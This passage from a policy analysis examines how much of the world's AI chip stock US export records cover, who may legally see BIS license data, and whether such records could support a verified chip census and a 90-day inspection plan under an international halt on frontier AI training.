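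| Licensed destinations outside China | 2 percent, assumed (1–4) | License file | 50–100 percent | 0.5–4 percent |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | 3 percent, partly assumed (2–6) | None before 19 November 2026 | 0–20 percent | 0–1.2 percent |
| China, foreign-made chips | 5.5 percent, by subtraction (3–8) | None, or a false address for smuggled chips | 0–5 percent | 0–0.4 percent |
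| China, Chinese-made chips | 4.5 percent, calculated (2.5–7) | None | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Total | 100 percent | | | 0.5–9 percent |

The low US figure still holds if the total is off by 10 percent, and the high one comes from Epoch's older count of known clusters. Using values near the middle of the assumed ranges, US export records give an address for about 3 percent of the total stock, or roughly 1 million of 31.4 million H100-equivalents.

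The share of chips with a confirmed location is even smaller. If a tenth of the 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal year 2025 had concerned AI chips, and officers had identified 1,000 chips in each check, they would have confirmed the location of 184,000 chips, less than 1 percent of the 20 million shipped by the end of 2025. Both assumptions are probably generous, and the checks may not have confirmed the location of any AI chips.

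If customs entries count as sale records for chips in the United States, US government files contain the name of a buyer or importer for about two-thirds to four-fifths of the world's stock. However, the chips in those entries would be hard to pick out because the tariff codes are broad.

Errors in the world total barely affect the result for export records. If the stock were 10 percent larger than estimated, a 3 percent share would become 2.7 percent. The guess about the Gulf matters far more, because moving from the bottom to the top of its range adds 3.5 percentage points to the share. A count of the AI chips in BIS's license files, matched with delivery reports, would remove most of that uncertainty.

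The November 2026 rule will slowly raise the share of the world's chips that the records cover. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will add another 62.5 million H100-equivalents in 2027, for a total of 102.5 million. If the five countries receive 3 percent of the new chips and every shipment is recorded, those records will cover just under 2 percent of the world's stock by the end of 2027, and some may list only the country. Extending the monthly report to sales within the United States, at the country's present 72 percent share, would cover about 44 percent of the stock.

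## Who may see the records

BIS could use its license files to count the Gulf's chips, which would replace the current guess, but US law makes those files confidential by default. Certain federal officials and members of Congress can demand the files, while foreign governments and researchers can only request them.

### The law on license data

The EAR rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, whose confidentiality section is 50 U.S.C. 4820(h). The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* requires BIS to withhold from the public anything it obtains through license applications, reporting and recordkeeping duties, or enforcement. This includes the licenses, the reasons for BIS's decisions, the monthly exporter reports and the results of end-use checks. The section also covers information the United States gives or receives under an international agreement, so chip declarations under a halt agreement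 could be secret too if BIS collected them under the Act.

The Secretary of Commerce may release the information after deciding that release is in the national interest. A requester who disagrees is unlikely to win in court, because the Act exempts such decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request existing federal records, but one of its exemptions covers records that another law makes secret. The confidentiality section invokes that exemption, so BIS can refuse a request without showing that release would cause harm. BIS also doesn't have to compile a total it doesn't already have. This secrecy is much older than the controls on AI chips. ProPublica's *50 USC App 2411(c)(1)* lists a clause from the previous export law among those that agencies cited to refuse requests.

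Shipment filings are confidential under a separate law, 13 U.S.C. 301(g). The Secretary of Commerce or a delegate can release them if secrecy would be contrary to the national interest, and the regulation in the eCFR expressly allows release to a limited audience with safeguards. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can all use the filings for enforcement. The public can get ship cargo manifests more easily, and a shipper's name and address stay confidential only if the shipper asks, but AI servers usually travel by air.

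The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, adds a criminal penalty. A federal employee who discloses a company's confidential business information without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. A lawful decision by the Secretary to release the information would provide that authority.

These laws restrict the government, not the companies, so a seller or data center operator can ordinarily show its own license and invoices to anyone unless a contract forbids it.

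### A request for one country's total

Suppose that in January 2028 several people ask how many AI chips BIS licensed for Malaysia in 2027. In this invented example, the answer is 60,000, under three licenses that cover 35,000 chips for one operator and 25,000 for another. The total leaves out chips that were shipped without a license to American companies, because the monthly reports cover those.

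| Who asks | How | What they would probably receive |
|---|---|---|
| Defense, Energy or State Department | Through the license review system | The applications they reviewed, enough to add up to 60,000 if they reviewed all three |
| Another federal agency | By asking BIS | Whatever BIS decides to share in this case |
| Chair or ranking minority member of a responsible congressional committee | By a request under the Act | All three files, with names, addresses and quantities |
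| Malaysia's government | Through diplomats | Nothing, unless the US government agrees to share |
| An international inspectorate | No procedure exists | Nothing, unless the US government agrees to share |
| A researcher or journalist | Freedom of information request | A refusal |

Even the fullest answer would be a poor estimate of deliveries. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Data Tools, Chip Controls Have Proven Partly Successful* reports that Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official, said companies use only about half of approved licenses.

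### Other US agencies

The Act requires agencies that enforce export controls to share relevant information with one another. But the departments that review license applications have had trouble getting it, according to *Export Controls* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

BIS processes applications in its own unclassified system and sends them to reviewers at the Defense, Energy and State Departments through a classified system. It keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified website, which only a few reviewers can open. Energy Department officials said they were not always aware that a report on a buyer existed. Reviewers from the three departments said they had sometimes recommended refusing a license just to start the dispute process, in which BIS provides more information.

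Defense officials also identified seven licenses from which they said BIS had removed conditions after the agencies had agreed on them. BIS acknowledged doing so for five, and said the conditions repeated the exporters' own promises or were unrelated to the sale. The Defense officials found out only when they looked up old licenses as precedents. So a reviewer who remembers that the agencies agreed to require delivery reports can't be sure that the final license requires them.

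GAO recommended that BIS give reviewers access to all relevant information and consult them before changing conditions. The Commerce Department accepted both recommendations, and BIS may have improved its practice since.

### Congress

The chair or ranking minority member of a responsible committee can demand any license file, so the minority party has access too. In December 2025 Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, both ranking Democrats, used this right to request the files on H200 sales to China. The Act sets no deadline, so they set their own, 12 January 2026 (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute*, 2025).

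Committees may not publish information that companies submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the China data in November 2026, its announcement cited the chairman's authority under the Act and mentioned no vote. The committee called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the Act's history. Reuters also called it unusual, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*.

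The U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires BIS to report some license data each year to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, even if neither committee requests it. For each application, the report lists the applicant, the end user, the end user's location, the type of goods, their estimated value and BIS's decision. It also gives the date, place and result of each end-use check. The first report was due in August 2026.

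The law doesn't require the report to give the number of units, so a committee would have to estimate the number of chips from their value. The report also covers only companies that are in a D:5 country and also on either the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users. It would therefore contain nothing about Malaysia, or about a Chinese cloud company on neither list. It may not contain many approvals either, since BIS granted only 16 new licenses to Entity List companies in the last three quarters of 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out that the committees could already request everything in the report.

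The House committee's chairman, Brian Mast, has proposed a stronger measure, the AI Overwatch Act. It would require the administration to notify lawmakers before AI chip exports to China and other adversaries, and let Congress block the sales, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). The committee approved his chip export bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Lawmakers would get earlier warning of sales to China but still wouldn't be notified of sales to Malaysia.

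### Foreign governments and inspectors

The confidentiality section doesn't provide for sharing license files with foreign governments. It doesn't clearly forbid this either, since it bars "public disclosure" and an ally could promise to keep the files secret. But an official who shared them without clear authority would risk breaking the Trade Secrets Act, so a cautious department would want a decision from the Secretary first. Whether Malaysia gets the list of Nvidia's customers it requested therefore depends on the US government's goodwill.

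Congress wrote clearer rules in a newer law on American investment in foreign technology companies, 50 U.S.C. 4588. That law also makes companies' information confidential, but it lets the Secretary share information with an ally or partner where national security requires it, and it allows the publication of anonymized data. A similar clause on sharing in the export law would settle whether BIS may answer Malaysia.

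The Chemical Weapons Convention also offers a precedent for giving international inspectors access to confidential company information. Its inspections are carried out by the Technical Secretariat, an international staff in The Hague. *Confidentiality of information*, a section of the U.S. Code from the law that implements the treaty, exempts companies' information from freedom of information requests but allows its disclosure to the Secretariat. Commerce Department rules reproduced by CustomsMobile close enforcement hearings to the public by default to protect the same information. A halt agreement would probably need a similar law before inspectors could rely on regular access to BIS's files.

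### Researchers and the public

Outsiders normally get only the broad totals in BIS's annual report. They can add scattered facts from court cases, company accounts and politicians. Meeks and Warren, for example, wrote in their letter that BIS had approved tens of thousands of advanced chips, worth an estimated $1 billion, for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

What reaches the public also depends on politics. The China figures were six months old when a committee chairman chose to publish them.

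### The reasons for secrecy and for openness

License files contain customer lists and prices that a rival seller would want, and they can reveal a buyer's expansion plans to its competitors. The House release showed that Alibaba had sought about 950,000 chips and received approval for 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. In Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025), a lawyer warns that exporters could sue over a leak, but their reputation would already be damaged by then.

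Some files also draw on intelligence. If BIS published its reasons for refusing a buyer that looked respectable, the buyer might work out who had informed on it. Publishing the addresses where chips are kept could help thieves, and companies might volunteer less information to BIS if they expected it to be made public.

But secrecy prevents outsiders from catching mistakes. BIS has few people to check whether a buyer's office exists, while journalists, rival companies and local researchers could do so in many countries at once. For example, the public could connect Nvidia's China applications with two empty offices only because the committee released the firms' names. Open records would also let Congress and voters judge whether BIS is following its own policy.

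Most of the arguments for secrecy concern names, prices, addresses and sources. They are much weaker against publishing a country's total. American law already accepts this for weapons, though it keeps counts of licensed AI chips secret by default. The Arms Export Control Act also protects license applications, but the countries, types and quantities of licensed arms are public unless the President decides otherwise, as eCFR's *Disclosure of information* notes.

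### Publishing totals

BIS could publish the number of chips licensed for each country without new legislation if the Secretary found that doing so was in the national interest. Its dashboard for the AI Diffusion Rule was meant to publish similar figures for computing power.

A total can still reveal confidential figures if there are few buyers. In the Malaysian case, the operator with 35,000 chips could subtract its own number from 60,000 and learn that its only competitor had 25,000. If BIS updated the total after every license, anyone could work out the size of each license from the change in the total.

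If BIS published the figures once a year and rounded them to the nearest 10,000, the larger operator could tell only that its competitor had between 20,000 and 30,000 chips. Rounding would change each country's figure by at most 5,000 chips, which is tiny compared with an error of 2 million H100-equivalents in the world total. If a country had only one buyer, BIS could combine that country's figure with a neighbor's.

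The harder problem is trust. A foreign government has no way to check a total that BIS publishes.

### Letting a third party check

An independent auditor could read the full files and publish only a conclusion, such as "60,000 chips licensed, 30,000 delivered". No accreditation system exists yet, but Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private auditors and give them secure access to shipment filings. The auditors would trace a random sample of chips through contracts, transport papers and the receiving site's records.

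Much of this access could start under current law. A company can already open its own files to an auditor, and BIS could make that a license condition. BIS could also share shipment filings under the existing exception for limited release. A new statute would be a safer basis for giving auditors routine access to license files, because that access would otherwise depend on each Secretary's view of the national interest.

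An auditor that the exporter chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so BIS would need to repeat some audits itself. GAO doesn't have this conflict of interest. It already has a legal right to the files, so it could count the chips licensed for Malaysia and report the number to Congress. But a rival government is very unlikely to accept an American agency's count, and might not accept one from an auditor accredited by such an agency.

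### Sealing the record now

BIS could also use what cryptographers call a commitment to prove later that it had not altered its records, without showing them to anyone today. It would put the year's license records in one file, add a long random number, and run the result through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. BIS would publish the fingerprint and keep the file and the random number secret.

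If inspectors received the file in 2030, they would repeat the calculation and compare the fingerprints. Changing a single quantity from 25,000 to 35,000 would produce a different fingerprint. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents. If BIS sealed only the total for Malaysia without it, someone with a laptop could test every value up to a million in seconds and find the match.

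BIS could reveal one license record at a time and keep the others secret. It would first make a fingerprint of each record combined with its own random number. It would then combine the fingerprints in pairs, repeat until only one remained, and publish that one. To prove later that a particular license was among 30,500 records, BIS would reveal that record, its random number and about 15 other fingerprints, one for each round of pairing. Fifteen rounds are enough for up to 2^15, or 32,768, records.

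A matching fingerprint shows only that nobody has changed the record since BIS sealed it. If the seller gave a false address or BIS left out a license, the fingerprint would still match. The method is therefore most useful if BIS starts using it before anyone negotiates a halt, when BIS has less reason to falsify its files. Publishing a fingerprint should need no new legislation, since it reveals nothing about the contents. Opening the file to foreign inspectors would require the Secretary's approval or a change in the law.

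## Whether the records could support a census for a halt

The BIS files would not amount to a census for a halt, even if the Secretary of Commerce opened all of them to foreign inspectors. A census would have to list every group of chips above a chosen size and the building where each group is now. Owners would have to report moves as they happen, and rival states would need to be able to check the evidence themselves. BIS collects its records to enforce export law, which requires much less.

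### How small a cluster matters

The size to choose depends on how much training the halt forbids. Proposals usually measure training by the total number of calculations in a run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. This is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24. A halt aimed only at the frontier could set the limit higher, perhaps at 10^26, which Belfield describes as the standard level for extra government scrutiny in 2024.

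An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so the least time a cluster needs to reach the limit is

time = training limit ÷ (number of H100s × 10^15 per second)

Real training takes longer because chips spend some time waiting for data. The last column gives the treaty's schedule for registering clusters above each size.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Least time to 10^24 FLOP | Least time to 10^26 FLOP | Registered by |
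|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

The treaty covers any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. That is two eight-chip servers, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the limit on training were 10^26 operations, inspectors could ignore clusters of a few hundred chips, provided each cluster trained alone.

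But clusters can work together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that splits 100,000 H100s evenly across 20 data centers, with 5,000 in each. If splitting up the run made it 30 percent more expensive, a government determined to cheat could easily pay the difference. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, and roughly 500 data centers around the world already had more than 10 megawatts.

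Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would, in two years, take about 1,100 chips at the low end of that range and three at the high end. A census that ignores small clusters would therefore become less useful every year unless the halt also restricted research, as the treaty would.

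### How the proposals would find chips already in use

Belfield points out that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while export-controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. This makes new chips much easier to track than those already installed. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of installed chips.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines a global registry, custody records, checks on buyers and export controls. These measures apply mostly where companies make, distribute or rent out chips, so they would work better for updating an existing count than for making the first one.

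For existing chips, Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors check each country's declarations against a random sample of chips and use cameras to detect removals. Owners might have to move their chips into fewer buildings to make this manageable.

Declarations don't reveal sites that a government wants to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests searching for such sites with infrared images and the records of companies that supply other specialized data center parts. The search could miss underwater or otherwise well-hidden sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater sites large enough for frontier training.

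The treaty's appendix describes the most detailed method. Owners would declare their clusters, and investigators would compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server builders. The investigators would also use power data, satellite images, interviews and whistleblowers. An unusually high power draw would justify a visit, and inspectors might check every aluminum smelter in case someone had converted one into a data center. Governments could pay owners to hand over small clusters and broken chips.

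Scher and colleagues expect sales records to be very useful to national authorities for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, and less reliable below that. Satellites also work best on the largest sites. Their methods do not include export license files, although these would record some of the same sales.

These proposals are only partly independent of one another. Barnett and Scher both worked on the treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart. The agreement among the proposals is therefore weak evidence that the approach would work, and nobody has tried it on a whole country.

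### How the US records score

The table scores each record as it stands under the November 2026 rule.

| Record | Complete above a chosen size | Current location | Updated when chips move | Rival states can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export license files | No; only sales that need a license | Partly; planned address | Only if the move needs a license | No; confidential |
| Shipment filings (EEI) | No; only exports from the United States | Partly; consignee at shipment | No | No; confidential |
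| Monthly exporter reports | No; American companies in five countries | Partly; country, perhaps a site | Partly; not for local moves or most departures | No; confidential |
| Foundry reports | No; they omit Nvidia and Huawei | No | No | No; confidential |
| US customs entries | Partly; most imported chips, under broad codes | Partly; sometimes a warehouse | No | No; no sharing arrangement known |
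| End-use checks | No; selected sales | Yes, on the day, for chips the officer identified | Only with another visit | Partly, if local officials attend |
| Data Center VEU and AI Diffusion Rule reports | No known data | No known data | No known data | No known data |

Combining the records would not fix the first column, because no export record covers chips that stay in the United States or that China makes for itself. The last column depends more on law and diplomacy than on data.

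### The case for starting with the records

A census doesn't have to find every chip at once. Barnett says most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, and the treaty's schedule depends on this. Registering the largest clusters first would cover most chips within days, though most clusters are small and would take much longer to find. Belfield argues that governments could oversee frontier AI by concentrating on the 5 to 10 largest companies.

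*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced, or 78 percent, to the company that owns them, and that they could trace all but about a million of the rest. A government that knows who owns a chip but not its address can ask the owner where it is.

Old records are useful for checking census answers. Sellers wrote them before a halt gave anyone a new reason to hide chips, so they would be harder to dismiss than records written afterward. Scher and colleagues say that even secret government projects have probably bought chips through ordinary suppliers at some point.

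Export enforcement also lets governments practice verification. Avellar and Grunewald argue that officials could test inspections, video checks and timed replies on exported chips before an international agreement depends on these methods. If inspectors can't recognize a dummy server, it would be better to find out during a smuggling case than in the first week of a halt.

### The case against relying on them

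US export records have the least information about the places that matter most for a halt. The United States and China together have about 82 percent of the world's AI computing power, but most of the addresses in the records are in the Gulf and other regions where few companies train frontier models.

China would also have good reason to distrust a census based on BIS's files. The files describe what Chinese companies bought, and in some cases what they may have smuggled, but contain almost nothing about American data centers. A census that started from them would expose China's chips while relying on the United States to declare its own. The treaty avoids this by having the United States and China each verify the other independently.

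Barnett warns that a halt could miss smuggled chips, chips that governments stockpiled beforehand, and chips in military data centers closed to inspectors. A country that stayed outside the agreement could keep its chips without declaring any.

Careful checks of declared sites would not reveal undeclared ones. Avellar and Grunewald note that international nuclear inspectors once concentrated on declared facilities, which contributed to their failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program before the early 1990s. The inspectors later began to consider everything known about a country's nuclear capabilities. Export license records have a similar limitation because they lead inspectors to sites that somebody has already disclosed.

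The million chips that *How to Catch a GPU* leaves unaccounted for could be enough to train a frontier model. If they were all as powerful as an H100 and worked together perfectly, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in 28 hours. They are probably scattered among many owners, but a tenth of them in one government's hands could do it in 12 days.

### Where the two views part

The disagreement is partly about cluster size. For sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, the records are a useful supplement to satellite images and owners' declarations. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a site with 100,000 as difficult to hide, though it does not rule out hidden sites of either size. For clusters of 16, the records are nearly useless, because someone can buy that many in one small order and move them in a van.

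The two sides also differ on how many missing chips a halt could tolerate. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. Anthropic was using an estimated 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a secret project would have to be limited to about 12,000, or 0.03 percent of the 40 million projected for the end of 2026. Even 12,000 could reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months. Extending that to a year would require a limit of about 3,200.

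These limits apply to the chips that one government or company could use together, not to the world total. A thousand universities with 12 forgotten chips each are much less dangerous than one military base with 12,000. This strengthens the case for using the records, because investigators can concentrate on the few actors able to assemble that many chips.

A census would also take time to prepare. The treaty calls for registering clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents by Day 10, on the assumption that governments were already monitoring them before the agreement took effect. With a year's warning, BIS could start that monitoring by adding addresses and serial numbers to the monthly reports, extending the foundry reports to Nvidia, and surveying American owners. Without that warning, officials would spend the first weeks of the halt compiling a list of clusters.

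The skeptics are right that the records can't support a halt that begins soon and tolerates only a few thousand missing chips, even as the main source for a single region. The other side has the better argument about preparation, because most of the improvements are useful for export enforcement even if no halt happens.

### A plan for the first 90 days

The plan below is built from the proposals and records described above. No government has adopted it, and the numbers of sites and inspection teams are invented. It assumes that the United States and China have agreed to a halt, that other countries with many chips have joined, and that each inspection team has members from both powers. The goal is to locate every site with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents by Day 90. This schedule is much slower than the treaty's because it doesn't assume earlier monitoring.

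| Days | Records | Declarations | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Designers' and server builders' sales lists; BIS files on China and the Gulf | Largest operators list their sites; all operators give notice of moves | Observers go to known sites above 10,000 |
| 11–30 | Monthly reports; sellers' files on allied countries | All other covered operators declare their chips | Observers watch for removals |
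| 31–60 | Officials match serial numbers with declarations | Operators explain differences | Teams sample large sites and visit suspicious ones |
| 61–90 | Officials repeat the match | Operators update their declarations | Teams finish the random visits and return to problem sites |

The first records to obtain are the chip designers' serial numbers and the server builders' customer lists. Unlike BIS's export license files, these cover sales within the United States. China would have to obtain the same information from Huawei and its other chip designers.

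BIS should then match its license files with EEI filings for the H200s sent to China. The Gulf files come next, along with any delivery reports. For Japan and other allied countries, officials would start with the sellers' invoices and the new files on data centers' customers. Customs entries can wait, because separating AI chips from other hardware would take too long.

Mandatory declarations have to cover what the records mostly miss, which is chips inside the United States, Chinese-made chips and old sales that needed no license. They should apply to any operator with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents across all its sites, so that an operator with 5,000 can't avoid declaring them by splitting them among ten buildings. As in the treaty, each declaration would list the chips' locations, models, quantities, serial numbers and network connections. Operators would give 14 days' notice before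 moving any chips, and a broken chip would stay on the list until someone had witnessed its destruction.

Owners of smuggled chips won't declare them if doing so leads to prosecution. The United States could offer an amnesty for past export violations to anyone who declares by Day 30. This would reward some smugglers, but for a halt, listing their chips matters more than convicting them. The two powers would also have to agree on access to military sites before Day 1, since a single exempt base could hold an entire secret project.

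Suppose operators declare 100 sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents and 500 smaller ones. Teams would visit all 100 large sites and check 299 random chips at each, so they would probably notice if 1 percent of a site's chips were missing. At a site with a million chips, 1 percent is 10,000, close to the total tolerance of 12,000. Teams would also visit 59 of the smaller sites at random, which gives at least a 95 percent chance of finding a false declaration if 5 percent of those sites' declarations are false.

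Another 60 visits would go to suspicious places, including the premises of buyers in the sales lists who declared nothing, buildings with unexplained power use, and sites in Johor and Batam where the declared tenant doesn't match other evidence. If a large site takes a week and a team can visit three of the others in a week, the work comes to about 140 team-weeks, or 18 teams for eight weeks, which is ambitious. Inspectors under START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, made hundreds of visits over the treaty's first few years. BIS has so few officers abroad that most of the American inspectors would have to come from elsewhere.

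Some signs of failure would be obvious, such as a government refusing entry to a known large site or the same serial number appearing in two buildings. Unclaimed serial numbers are harder to interpret, because a chip failure rate of 0.45 percent would explain about 180,000 of 40 million chips a year, 15 times the tolerance. The warning sign would be thousands of unclaimed chips sold to the same buyer or into the same country, with no dead chips presented to account for them.

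Officials could also test the list of sites with a method that biologists use to count animals. A separate team, without access to the declarations, would look for data centers using satellite images, power records and whistleblowers. If it found 80 sites above the threshold and 72 were among the 600 declared, the estimated total would be

600 × 80 ÷ 72 ≈ 667

About 67 sites would be undeclared, and the team would have found only eight of them. The true number could well be higher, because a government that hides a site from the declaration will also try to hide it from satellites. If the estimate were still that far above the declared number on Day 90, the parties would know they did not have a census.
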